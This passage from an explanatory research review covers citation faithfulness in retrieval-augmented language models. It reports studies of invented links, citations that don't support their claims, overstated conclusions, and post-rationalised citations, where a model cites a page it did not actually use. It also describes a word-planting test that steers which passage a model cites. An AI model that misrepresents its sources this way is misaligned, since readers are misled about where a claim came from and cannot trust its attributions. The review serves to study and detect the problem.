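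2 · (1/3 · 1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4

This seems harsh, since each page supports part of its sentence. *ALiiCE* (2024) argues that ALCE can mark a reasonable citation as redundant, like the one to page 2 here, and proposes scoring the separate claims within a sentence. The cited pages support three of the answer's four claims, so its score would be 75% if we just counted claims. A claim that no cited page supports can still be true, and the canal is in fact about 193 kilometres long.

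Automatic judges add errors of their own. ALCE's entailment model can't detect partial support, so its precision scores are lower than those from human evaluation. A judge also needs to be given the whole passage. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) initially reported that the sources supported 18.9% of cited claims from an ordinary RAG system and 40.2% from a wiki that a language model had compiled, but the judge had been given shortened passages. With the full passages, the RAG system scored higher, at 53.8% to the wiki's 41.5%.

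### Invented links and references

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten AI systems. They counted a link as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no saved copy. By this measure, the systems invented 3–13% of their links. In total, 5–18% of links failed to load, including links to real pages that had since disappeared. The archive misses some real pages, so some links counted as invented may have once worked.

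Two of the systems were deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems with simpler search. Most of the agents' invented links came from Google's, which invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of broken links in their final answers fell below 1%, so invented links are fairly easy to fix.

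References without links are harder to check automatically. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with the records in PubMed, a database of medical research. Only 49.34% of the references were correct in every detail. A typing error counted the same as a serious mistake, so the model didn't necessarily invent the other half. The researchers didn't check whether the correctly cited studies supported the claims.

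### Real pages that don't support the claim

Medical question answering allows a fairly controlled test because researchers can supply the documents. In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) asked four language models 500 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and supplied three or five PubMed abstracts with each question. An entailment model then checked whether each cited abstract supported the sentence that cited it. The abstract supported the sentence in only 27–41% of these pairs, and the rate fell when the language models received up to 15 abstracts.

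Poor search results don't seem to be the main cause of inaccurate citations. When Ma and colleagues supplied the documents that experts had marked as relevant, the answers improved but the citations were hardly more accurate. Some citations may fail because the test is strict. A sentence that combines facts from two abstracts could fail when checked against each one alone, even if the two together fully support it.

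Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on the open web, using 130 research questions and a language model as the judge. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page. But the share of cited facts that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Citations became less reliable when models were allowed more searches and other tool calls. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of facts supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble keeping track of so many sources. Their scoring may exaggerate the problem, because it applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, including any it was not meant to cover.

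*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, is the largest test of news answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 responses, partly on whether the sources supported the claims, and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity.

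These figures also include responses with missing or unverifiable sources, so they don't measure only unsupported claims. For example, 42% of Gemini's responses had no direct links. In an answer about fires in Los Angeles, Gemini repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five links went to CBC News. The journalists had asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own organisations where possible, and the EBU suspects this made Gemini more likely to name broadcasters it hadn't cited.

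*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises SourceCheckup, a 2025 study of seven language models' medical answers. Between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The rate for whole responses is higher because a response with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported. If each statement had an independent 10% chance of being unsupported, about 65% of ten-statement responses would contain at least one unsupported statement.

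Research on this question usually starts from a 2023 audit of four AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang. According to *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, the engines' citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. We can't tell from these numbers whether citations have improved since, because later audits used different questions, judges and definitions of support.

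### Claims that go further than the evidence

A page can also support part of a claim, or a weaker version of it. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), a language model compared 200 claims about rare diseases with the abstracts cited for them. The abstracts directly entailed 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. The rest were on the right topic but didn't state the claim. A developer could therefore report 99% accuracy by counting every citation that doesn't contradict its claim, or 53% by counting only those that directly entail it.

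*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied conclusions that are stronger than the evidence as a whole supports. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched for exceptions and counterevidence. A judge then rated the overstatement from 1 (none) to 5. A conclusion supported by several cited pages could still be rated as overstated if others showed that it held only under certain conditions.

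The judge rated about a quarter of conclusions from OpenAI's Sol 5.6 as materially overstated (a score of 3 or more), compared with about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more in a sample.

The systems probably overstated conclusions partly because they had read very little of what they cited. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna were typically extracts of about 585 characters. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the documents or only the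 instructions helped much less.

### How citations affect trust

Citations can make an answer more convincing even when they have nothing to do with it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, which were relevant web pages for some participants and random pages from earlier participants' questions for others.

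People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, although relevant citations increased trust more. Five citations were no more convincing than one. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), and checking meant hovering over the citation number to see the web address. They rated the answers they checked lower. When they checked random citations, the average rating was 7.55, not significantly different from 7.73 for answers without citations.

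Seeing an irrelevant address may well have lowered people's trust. But participants chose which citations to check instead of being randomly assigned to check them, so they may also have checked the answers they already doubted. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Ding and colleagues found the citations in this experiment by running a web search after ChatGPT had finished writing, so even the relevant ones had not contributed to the answers. If such a search found a page that entailed each sentence, the answer would score 100% on AIS and on ALCE's recall and precision, so a perfect score can't rule out post-rationalisation.

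## How often do models cite passages they did not use?

Nobody has a reliable figure, because a citation to a page the model used looks the same as a citation to a page it matched to its answer afterwards. Researchers have instead tested whether copying a few words of an answer into a passage that doesn't support it changes which passage the model cites. A small open model moved its citation to the altered passage for 3–15% of cited sentences, depending on the dataset. Citations therefore depend partly on wording, but a moved citation doesn't prove that the answer came from memory.

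Abbas and colleagues call a citation post-rationalised if the passage supports the claim but had no causal effect on it. Wallat and colleagues use the term more broadly, including for some citations of passages that don't support the claim. For example, a model that can name Germany's capital without any documents might cite one about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". Citations of this second kind are easier to recognise, and Wallat and colleagues designed a test to provoke them.

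### Planting words in a passage

They reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the context should not change a faithful citation, as long as the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The test used 1,444 questions from real users, with five Wikipedia passages for each:

1. The model answers a question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it names Carl Weathers and cites two passages.
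2. The researchers copy the cited words, "Carl Weathers", to the end of another passage, such as one about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. They ask the question again with the doctored passage in the context.
4. If the model writes the same words again, they check whether it now cites the doctored passage for them.

In this example, the model cited the Nixon passage alongside the two it had cited before. The researchers tried three kinds of passage:

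| Passage that received the words | Cases | Model repeated the words | Model cited the doctored passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for a different question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant according to the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for another part of the answer | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages are shares of the cases in which the model repeated the copied words. When the researchers doctored a relevant passage that Command R+ had not cited, and the model repeated the copied words, it cited that passage 57% of the time. It did both in 273 of all 702 cases, or 39%. The 57% became the study's best-known result, partly because the abstract describes it as a share of citations, which could easily mislead a reader into thinking that more than half of Command R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful.

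The published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025) also checks whether the doctoring had added the answer to the passages. The researchers gave the model each of the 273 doctored passages it had cited, one at a time, and it wrote the same words in 57 cases. When they gave it the passages it had originally cited, it did so in 111 cases. Most of the doctored passages were therefore probably not enough to produce the answer, but the model also failed to repeat the words in most cases when given its original sources. Wallat and colleagues suggest that small changes in the context can change the wording of an answer, and that some of the original citations may have been unfaithful too.

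### A control for the planting test

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control. They told the model to use only the five passages supplied and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to another passage. They then had the model answer again, found the sentence that best matched the original, and checked which passage it cited.

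In the Heath Ledger example, Qwen was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and first cited an article about Ledger. Once the Batman cartoon's plot summary ended with "Heath Ledger plays the", the model cited the cartoon instead, even though the article was still in its context.

A model might sometimes cite the doctored passage even without the planted words. To allow for this, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate for the same context without them:

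effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The second term depends on which passage receives the words:

- **A retrieved passage that the sentence did not cite.** Removing the planted words restores the original prompt. Qwen always chose the most probable next token, so it would give its original answer again, without citing this passage for the claim. The control rate is 0 by design.
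- **A passage from a different question.** This passage replaces one of the original five, so the researchers had to run the control. Across Qwen and three models trained from it, the new passage received a citation in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).
- **A passage that the answer already cites for another sentence.** If we count a citation anywhere in the answer, the control rate is 100%, because the researchers chose the passage for being cited.

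In the last of these settings, the model cited the doctored passage in 79–90% of cases, but after subtracting the control, the effect of planting was −10 to −21 percentage points. Without the control, the result would have looked like very widespread post-rationalisation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the effect was +11 to +20 points, although only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations attached to the copied words, so citations attached to other sentences don't explain their 55%.

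Khan and Bhuyan got their main results by inserting words into retrieved passages that a sentence had not cited. The table gives the percentage of sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage, for Qwen and the three models trained from it.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
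| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences explains RAGTruth's lower rates. A rate from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves on another.

These rates may be so much lower than 57% because the studies used different models, citation rules and scoring. Command R+ could cite several passages for the same words, and on average it cited about three of the five, so it could add a doctored passage without dropping another. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so it had to drop its original citation to cite the doctored passage. Khan and Bhuyan also scored the cases in which the model did not repeat the planted words, which Wallat and colleagues had left out.

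Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but the pooled figure for Qwen is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. More importantly, the figure is a count of citations that could be moved by pasting in four words, and these may not be the citations that were unfaithful in the original answers.

### Training for correct answers

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents, models that learn to search and read the results before answering. Their developers trained them from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding final answers that matched a reference answer. An agent that relies more on what it reads might cite more faithfully.

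Khan and Bhuyan found no sign of this. Only one of the twelve differences between an agent and Qwen was statistically significant, and it was in the wrong direction. R-Search moved its citations 3.0 percentage points more often than Qwen on RAGTruth. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from training. This is not very surprising, since the rewards did not depend on which passage the agent cited.

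The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers turned off the agents' searches and gave every model the same passages, so the agents were working in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for Qwen, so their scores cover somewhat different questions. The experiment also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any further training on search tasks.

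Khan and Bhuyan propose planting words in passages during training and penalising the model when its citation follows those words. This could make citations harder to manipulate. But a model could learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage and still answer from memory, then cite whichever passage agrees with its answer.

### Does a moved citation show an answer from memory?

The planted words give the model a reason to cite the doctored passage. The cartoon summary was already about the Joker, so adding "Heath Ledger plays the" brought it close to stating the answer. The prompt also included an instruction to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the doctored passage could count as following this instruction, but they did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often it does.

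The planted words may have contributed to the second answer. Wallat and colleagues say their test assumes that the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, but they did not check this assumption. If "Heath Ledger plays the" made the model more likely to name Ledger, citing the cartoon was partly faithful, although the cartoon had nothing to do with the original answer.

A moved citation also doesn't show where the answer came from. A model could take Ledger's name from the article about him, then select its citation by matching words. Its citation might move to the cartoon even though the answer came from the context. Another model could answer from training and cite the passage that best supports the answer. It would cite the article both times, so the test would miss a clear case of post-rationalisation. The true rate of post-rationalisation could therefore be higher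 or lower than the rate at which citations move.

Abbas and colleagues tested the source of the answer more directly by replacing facts in the passages with false ones, and found that 1.2–15.7% of claims came from memory. This range is similar to Khan and Bhuyan's, but that doesn't mean the results confirm each other, because Abbas and colleagues' test detects answers that don't follow the passages, while Khan and Bhuyan's detects citations that follow copied words. Abbas and colleagues also point out that the 57% comes from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour, so it doesn't estimate how often the behaviour normally occurs.

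The objection is weakest for passages from unrelated questions. Nixon's address is not evidence about *Rocky*, even with "Carl Weathers" added to the end. Command R+ cited such passages in 12% of the cases that Wallat and colleagues counted, and planting raised Qwen's rate by 2 to 11 percentage points. It's hard to explain these citations as careful use of the passages. They show that a model can choose a citation by matching words even when a better source is available.

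This shows that a citation is not a dependable record of where an answer came from. In Khan and Bhuyan's main test, the original passage stayed in the context, so a few words copied into another source were enough to change the citation even though the best evidence for the claim stayed the same. An unchanged citation doesn't show that the model used the cited source either. The original source usually shares many more words with the answer than the altered one does, so a model that only matched words would often keep its citation.

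Other superficial features affect citations. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding authorship information to the documents changed the quality of models' citations by 3–18%. The three models it tested favoured documents labelled as written by a human.

### How activation patching works

The planting test observes only the model's input and output. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to find out what makes it start a citation. They used activation patching, which replaces some of the numbers a model computes for one prompt with those it computed for another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

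1. Run the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat this for other components.

A large shift means the component carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The method can't identify components that do the same thing for both prompts, such as those that detect that the answer should be a place.

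Van Dort and Heuss compared prompts that differed only in the document. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and the irrelevant one was a sentence of the same form about something else. They instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

After the answer, the model could either write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured D, the model's score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop. The effect of a patch is then

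(D after patching − D with the irrelevant document) / (D with the relevant document − D with the irrelevant document)

when they copy activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant one. Suppose D is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, and a patch raises it from −2 to 1. The effect is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restores half of the preference for a citation.

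Researchers can also copy activations in the other direction, from the irrelevant run into the relevant one, to see whether this breaks the citation. This tests whether a component is necessary, while the first direction tests whether it is sufficient. As with deleting documents, the two tests can give different results. If a citation needs several components, disrupting one prevents the citation, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

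### What triggers the citation mark

Van Dort and Heuss found that many attention heads and multilayer perceptrons help trigger citations, particularly in layers 10 to 20 of the model's 32, and that no single component does so alone. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for a citation, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%. This suggests that several conditions must hold before the model starts a citation.

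One of these conditions seems to be that the same name appears in the document and the question. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the result affects how the model represents "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is identical in both prompts, patching the model's representation of "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model marks the name as one that also appears in the document, and that whether it cites depends heavily on this mark.

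This would help explain why the Batman cartoon was cited. However, the researchers' prompts may exaggerate the role of names. The relevant documents both named the subject of the question and answered it, while the irrelevant ones were randomly chosen facts that would normally do neither. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A document that mentioned Uganda without giving its capital would be a better test of whether a matching name is enough.

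Van Dort and Heuss found that a model's representation of its answer was not among the most important influences on whether it cited a document. We might expect that representation to have a strong effect if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. They suggest that the process that determines whether the model cites may run parallel to the one that produces the answer.

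The evidence suggests two separate processes but is incomplete. Late layers combine signals at the answer's last token, so that position still matters. If the model writes "Kampala" in both runs, its representation of the word may also differ little between them, however it arrived at the answer. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not check how many components the two processes share.

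Their attempts to control the citations give stronger evidence. Multiplying the outputs of the components that favour citation by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed how often the answers were correct. Multiplying the outputs of components that citations depend on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents and slightly reduced accuracy. A citation can therefore appear or disappear while the answer stays much the same.

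The separation was less clear on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. Strengthening the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. But the share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%, so these components may affect more than citations.

All of these results come from one model with 8 billion weights, and the patching experiments used short, artificial documents, one at a time. These experiments show what makes the model cite a document, but not how it chooses among five retrieved pages. Larger models, or models trained specifically to cite, may work differently.

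In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) examined citations in longer reports that two Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. When the cited document supported the sentence, the multilayer perceptrons, which researchers associate with stored facts, tended to make larger changes to the model's internal state as it wrote the citation. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model was checking the document against its memory. The same pattern could occur if the model had recalled the fact first and then cited a document that agreed. Because the labels record only whether the document supported the sentence, they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

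## Can a checker tell memory from use of the passage?

Some checkers can estimate whether a model already knew a fact, but none can yet reliably tell whether the model used that knowledge when a page in its context stated the same fact. The answer reads the same either way, so researchers change the fact in the pages and ask again, so that memory and the pages would lead to different answers.

### Changing the fact

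This is the substitution test. As Abbas and colleagues ran it, it has four steps:

1. Ask a question with retrieved pages, and find a value, such as "1869", that appears in both the answer and the pages.
2. Replace it everywhere in the pages with a false value, such as "1840".
3. Ask the same question again.
4. If the model now answers "1840", label the claim as coming from the context. If it still answers "1869", label it as coming from memory. Discard the case if the answer contains neither value, or both.

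The test goes back to Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In their example, a passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, and the model still answered "Germany". They summarised such results as a memorization ratio,

p_o / (p_o + p_s)

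where p_o is the share of edited questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s the share on which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, its ratio is 20/70, or about 0.29. On questions similar to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

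A low ratio is ambiguous because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, the model may never have known the original answer. In that case, it had no memory to compete with the passage. Training can also change the ratio. When Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to a model's training data, its ratio on one test set fell from 27% to 2%. They were studying how models handle conflicts between passages and memory, whereas Abbas and colleagues use the same edit to label where each claim came from.

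### How many claims came from memory

Abbas and colleagues ran the test on six open models, using 800 factual questions with five retrieved passages each. The table shows the claims that received a label.

| Model | Claims labelled as memory | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
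| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, although the evidence comes mostly from the gap between the smallest and largest models. Other factors matter too, since Llama-3.1-8B had a higher rate than a Qwen model nearly twice as large. The test covers only claims that contain a number, usually a date, and it produced no label in about a fifth of cases.

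The four largest models added citations to 89–100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the context. For example, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, although the edited passages gave the date as 1866.

An early version of the experiment changed the dates in the passages but not in their titles. Under the title "2016 Summer Olympics", a model could still read the true year even though the date in the text below was 2029, and the test would wrongly label its answer as memory. The researchers discovered this when people checked 97 labels and disagreed with 18, 15 of them for this reason. They then edited the titles too and dropped any question that contained the value itself. The measured memory rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Other substitution tests will also overstate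 memory if they leave a copy of the true value in the prompt.

The choice of false date matters almost as much:

| False date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years from the true one | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The rate for Qwen2.5-7B also rose from 5.4% to 12.6% when the prompt contained four worked examples instead of none. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

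Qwen2.5-14B often repeated the false value planted in the passage but added a warning that it might be wrong. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and could be a mistake in the source. Such warnings appeared in 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, compared with five for Llama-3.1-8B and one for Qwen2.5-7B. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the context because they assert the false value. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither treatment fits well, because these answers combine a value from the passage with a warning based on memory.

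### Rejecting a false date after using a true one

A model may use a page and still reject a false version of it. Suppose a model has a weak memory that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, and a page confirms that year. If a test changes the year on the page to 1669, the model may reject it as implausible and answer 1869 from memory. The test would then attribute the claim to memory, although the page contributed to the original answer.

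The rates for different false dates show that this objection is serious. The model wrote its original answer before anyone edited the pages, so the source of that answer can't depend on the false date chosen later. But the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B more than triples from the nearest false dates to the farthest. A distant date may make the model rely on memory when it hadn't before, while a near date may lead a model that recalled 1869 the first time to copy 1866 the second time. The test can therefore overcount or undercount memory, and the true rate could lie outside the measured range.

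Abbas and colleagues concede that their measure partly reflects how implausible the false date is, and that a model is right to reject an impossible date. They say it measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and they consider false dates 2–5 years from the true one to come closest to testing where the answer came from.

Other experiments show how much this resistance depends on the way false information is presented. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the capital. Replacing the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 0.19. Rewording the question alone changed how often one model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*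 (2026) cites earlier work in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time, and contrasts these passages with clumsy name swaps, which signal that something is wrong.

Dates may be an especially hard case. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number with a name or a place, their model went back to the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. It accepted replacements for names more often. Those edits were deliberately nonsensical, unlike changing one year to another, but a rate measured on dates may still not apply to people or places.

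In reply to the objection, Abbas and colleagues point to a check in which three people judged where 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers came from. The majority disagreed with the test's automatic label 20 times, and in 18 of these they chose "memory" where the label was "context". This suggests that the test undercounts memory. But the people judged the answers to the edited pages, and 15 of the 18 repeated the false date while objecting to it, so the judgements don't show where the original answers came from.

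### Ten ways to detect memory

The substitution test requires a second answer for every claim and works only if the claim contains a value that researchers can replace. Abbas and colleagues therefore tested whether methods that need less computation could predict the test's labels. They scored each method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen claim from memory gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen claim from the context.

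Suppose a detector scores two claims from memory at 0.9 and 0.4, and three claims from the context at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each memory claim with each context claim makes six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three context scores and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. The table shows averages over the six models.

| What the method measures | Number of methods | Mean AUROC |
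|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed value when it receives the passages | 2 | 0.79 |
| The same comparison over the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of deleting passages, or of keeping only some | 4 | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 1 | 0.51 |
| Balance of likelihoods between memory and passages (TrustMargin) | 1 | 0.46 |

Checking entailment was no better than guessing at telling memory from use of the passage. This is unavoidable in the ordinary case, where the page is right, because the score depends only on the question, the pages and the answer. Suppose the model copies "1869" from page 2 in one run and recalls it in another, but writes the same sentence with the same citation both times. Any checker that reads only the finished text must give both runs the same score, because the text is identical. Over many claims, a checker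 might beat chance by assuming that famous dates come from memory, but this would not show how the model produced a particular answer.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than Abbas and colleagues suggest. They attribute the result to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written, but the checker was given the edited passages, which contradicted the claims from memory. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory matched the date in a cited passage, while 96.5% of its cited claims from the context did. A simple search for the date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model missed these mismatches and on average gave the claims from memory higher support scores, 0.329 against 0.214. Three other entailment models did little better. The poor results therefore reflect weak checkers, although the argument from identical text would apply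 even to a perfect checker.

Deletion did somewhat better than entailment. The best methods compared the model's next-token predictions with and without the passages, at the point where it writes the disputed value. One of them uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Suppose a model without any pages gives "1869" a probability of 0.95 and "1867" 0.05. Its entropy is 0.29 bits. Another model has no idea and spreads its probability equally over ten years, for an entropy of 3.32 bits. With page 2 in the context, both give "1869" a probability of 0.99 and "1867" 0.01, so the entropy is 0.08 bits in both cases. The page lowered the first model's entropy by 0.21 bits and the second's by 3.24, so the first answer is more likely to have come from memory.

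The two models look the same once they have the page, which fits one of the study's clearest results. For five of the six models, the entropy and probability of the disputed value with the passages present predicted the label no better than chance. The useful information came from running the model without the passages.

Measuring the change at the date itself works better than measuring it over the whole sentence, because usually only one of the sentence's dozen or so tokens carries the disputed value. In practice, though, the disputed value wouldn't be identified in advance. When the researchers scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and used the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

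### Knowing a fact and using it

Even the best signal measures what the model has memorized, not whether its answer came from memory or the passage. Suppose a model has memorized that the canal opened in 1869 and receives a page that gives the same date. Its prediction without the page comes from a separate run, so it is the same whether the model recalls the date or copies it when given the page. With the page, its prediction is confident in both cases, so the change in entropy may be the same too.

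The signal still beats chance because models are more likely to answer from memory when they can produce the answer without a passage. Of the 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages, 13.2% were labeled "memory", compared with 2.9% of the 205 claims for which it could not. Even when it could produce the value unaided, the model usually followed the edited page.

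The AUROC was only 0.65 among those 220 claims, compared with 0.78 for all the claims. It was 0.81 among the facts the model didn't know, though that group contained six claims from memory. The detector is therefore weakest when either memory or the passage could have supplied the answer, which is when a user would most need it.

Giving a model a passage can change whether it answers from memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes a study of six models in which, in over 60% of cases, adding even an irrelevant passage made them disregard the answer they would have given without one. A model's answers without passages may therefore be a poor guide to how it answers with them.

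### When a warning is worth giving

A developer could use a detector to mark citations that probably don't show where the answer came from. Let p be the detector's precision, the share of its warnings that are right, and suppose that missing a claim from memory costs c times as much as a false warning. If the detector flags n claims, the correct warnings save c · p · n and the false ones cost (1 − p) · n. The net benefit is

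c · p · n − (1 − p) · n = n · [(1 + c) · p − 1]

which is positive only if

p > 1/(1 + c)

If the two errors are equally bad, c is 1 and more than half of the warnings must be right. None of the six models reached this. The highest precision was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B, so 100 warnings would correct 45 citations and cast doubt on 55 sound ones.

A detector with an AUROC of almost 0.8 can still give mostly false warnings, because AUROC ignores how rare claims from memory are. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector catches half of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It gives 40 correct warnings and 92 false ones, a precision of 30%. If missed claims and false warnings are equally bad, the detector is better than no detector only if it flags claims from memory at more than 11.5 times the rate at which it flags the others.

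A missed claim may well be the worse error, because it leaves a misleading citation in place, while a false warning only sends the reader to check a sound one. If a miss counts three times as much as a false warning, the threshold for flagging a claim falls to 1/4. Flagging then reduced the weighted error total by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3% for Llama, but did not reduce it for the other three models. When a miss counted five times as much, the reduction for Qwen2.5-14B was 46%, but the detector had to flag 35% of that model's claims. The calculation also assumes that readers act on every warning, and they may stop doing so if most warnings are wrong.

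### Reading the network's activations

Abbas and colleagues conclude that a detector that runs while the passages are present measures the wrong thing, but they tested only the model's output probabilities. Two answers with the same probabilities can come from different activations inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from these activations.

Early probes took their labels from the substitution test. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave models statements that contradicted what they had memorised, such as that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan, and then asked about the same fact. They used the model's answer to label each case as memory or use of the passage. The best probe was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But such a probe may learn to recognise how a model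 resolves contradictions, which are rare in ordinary retrieval.

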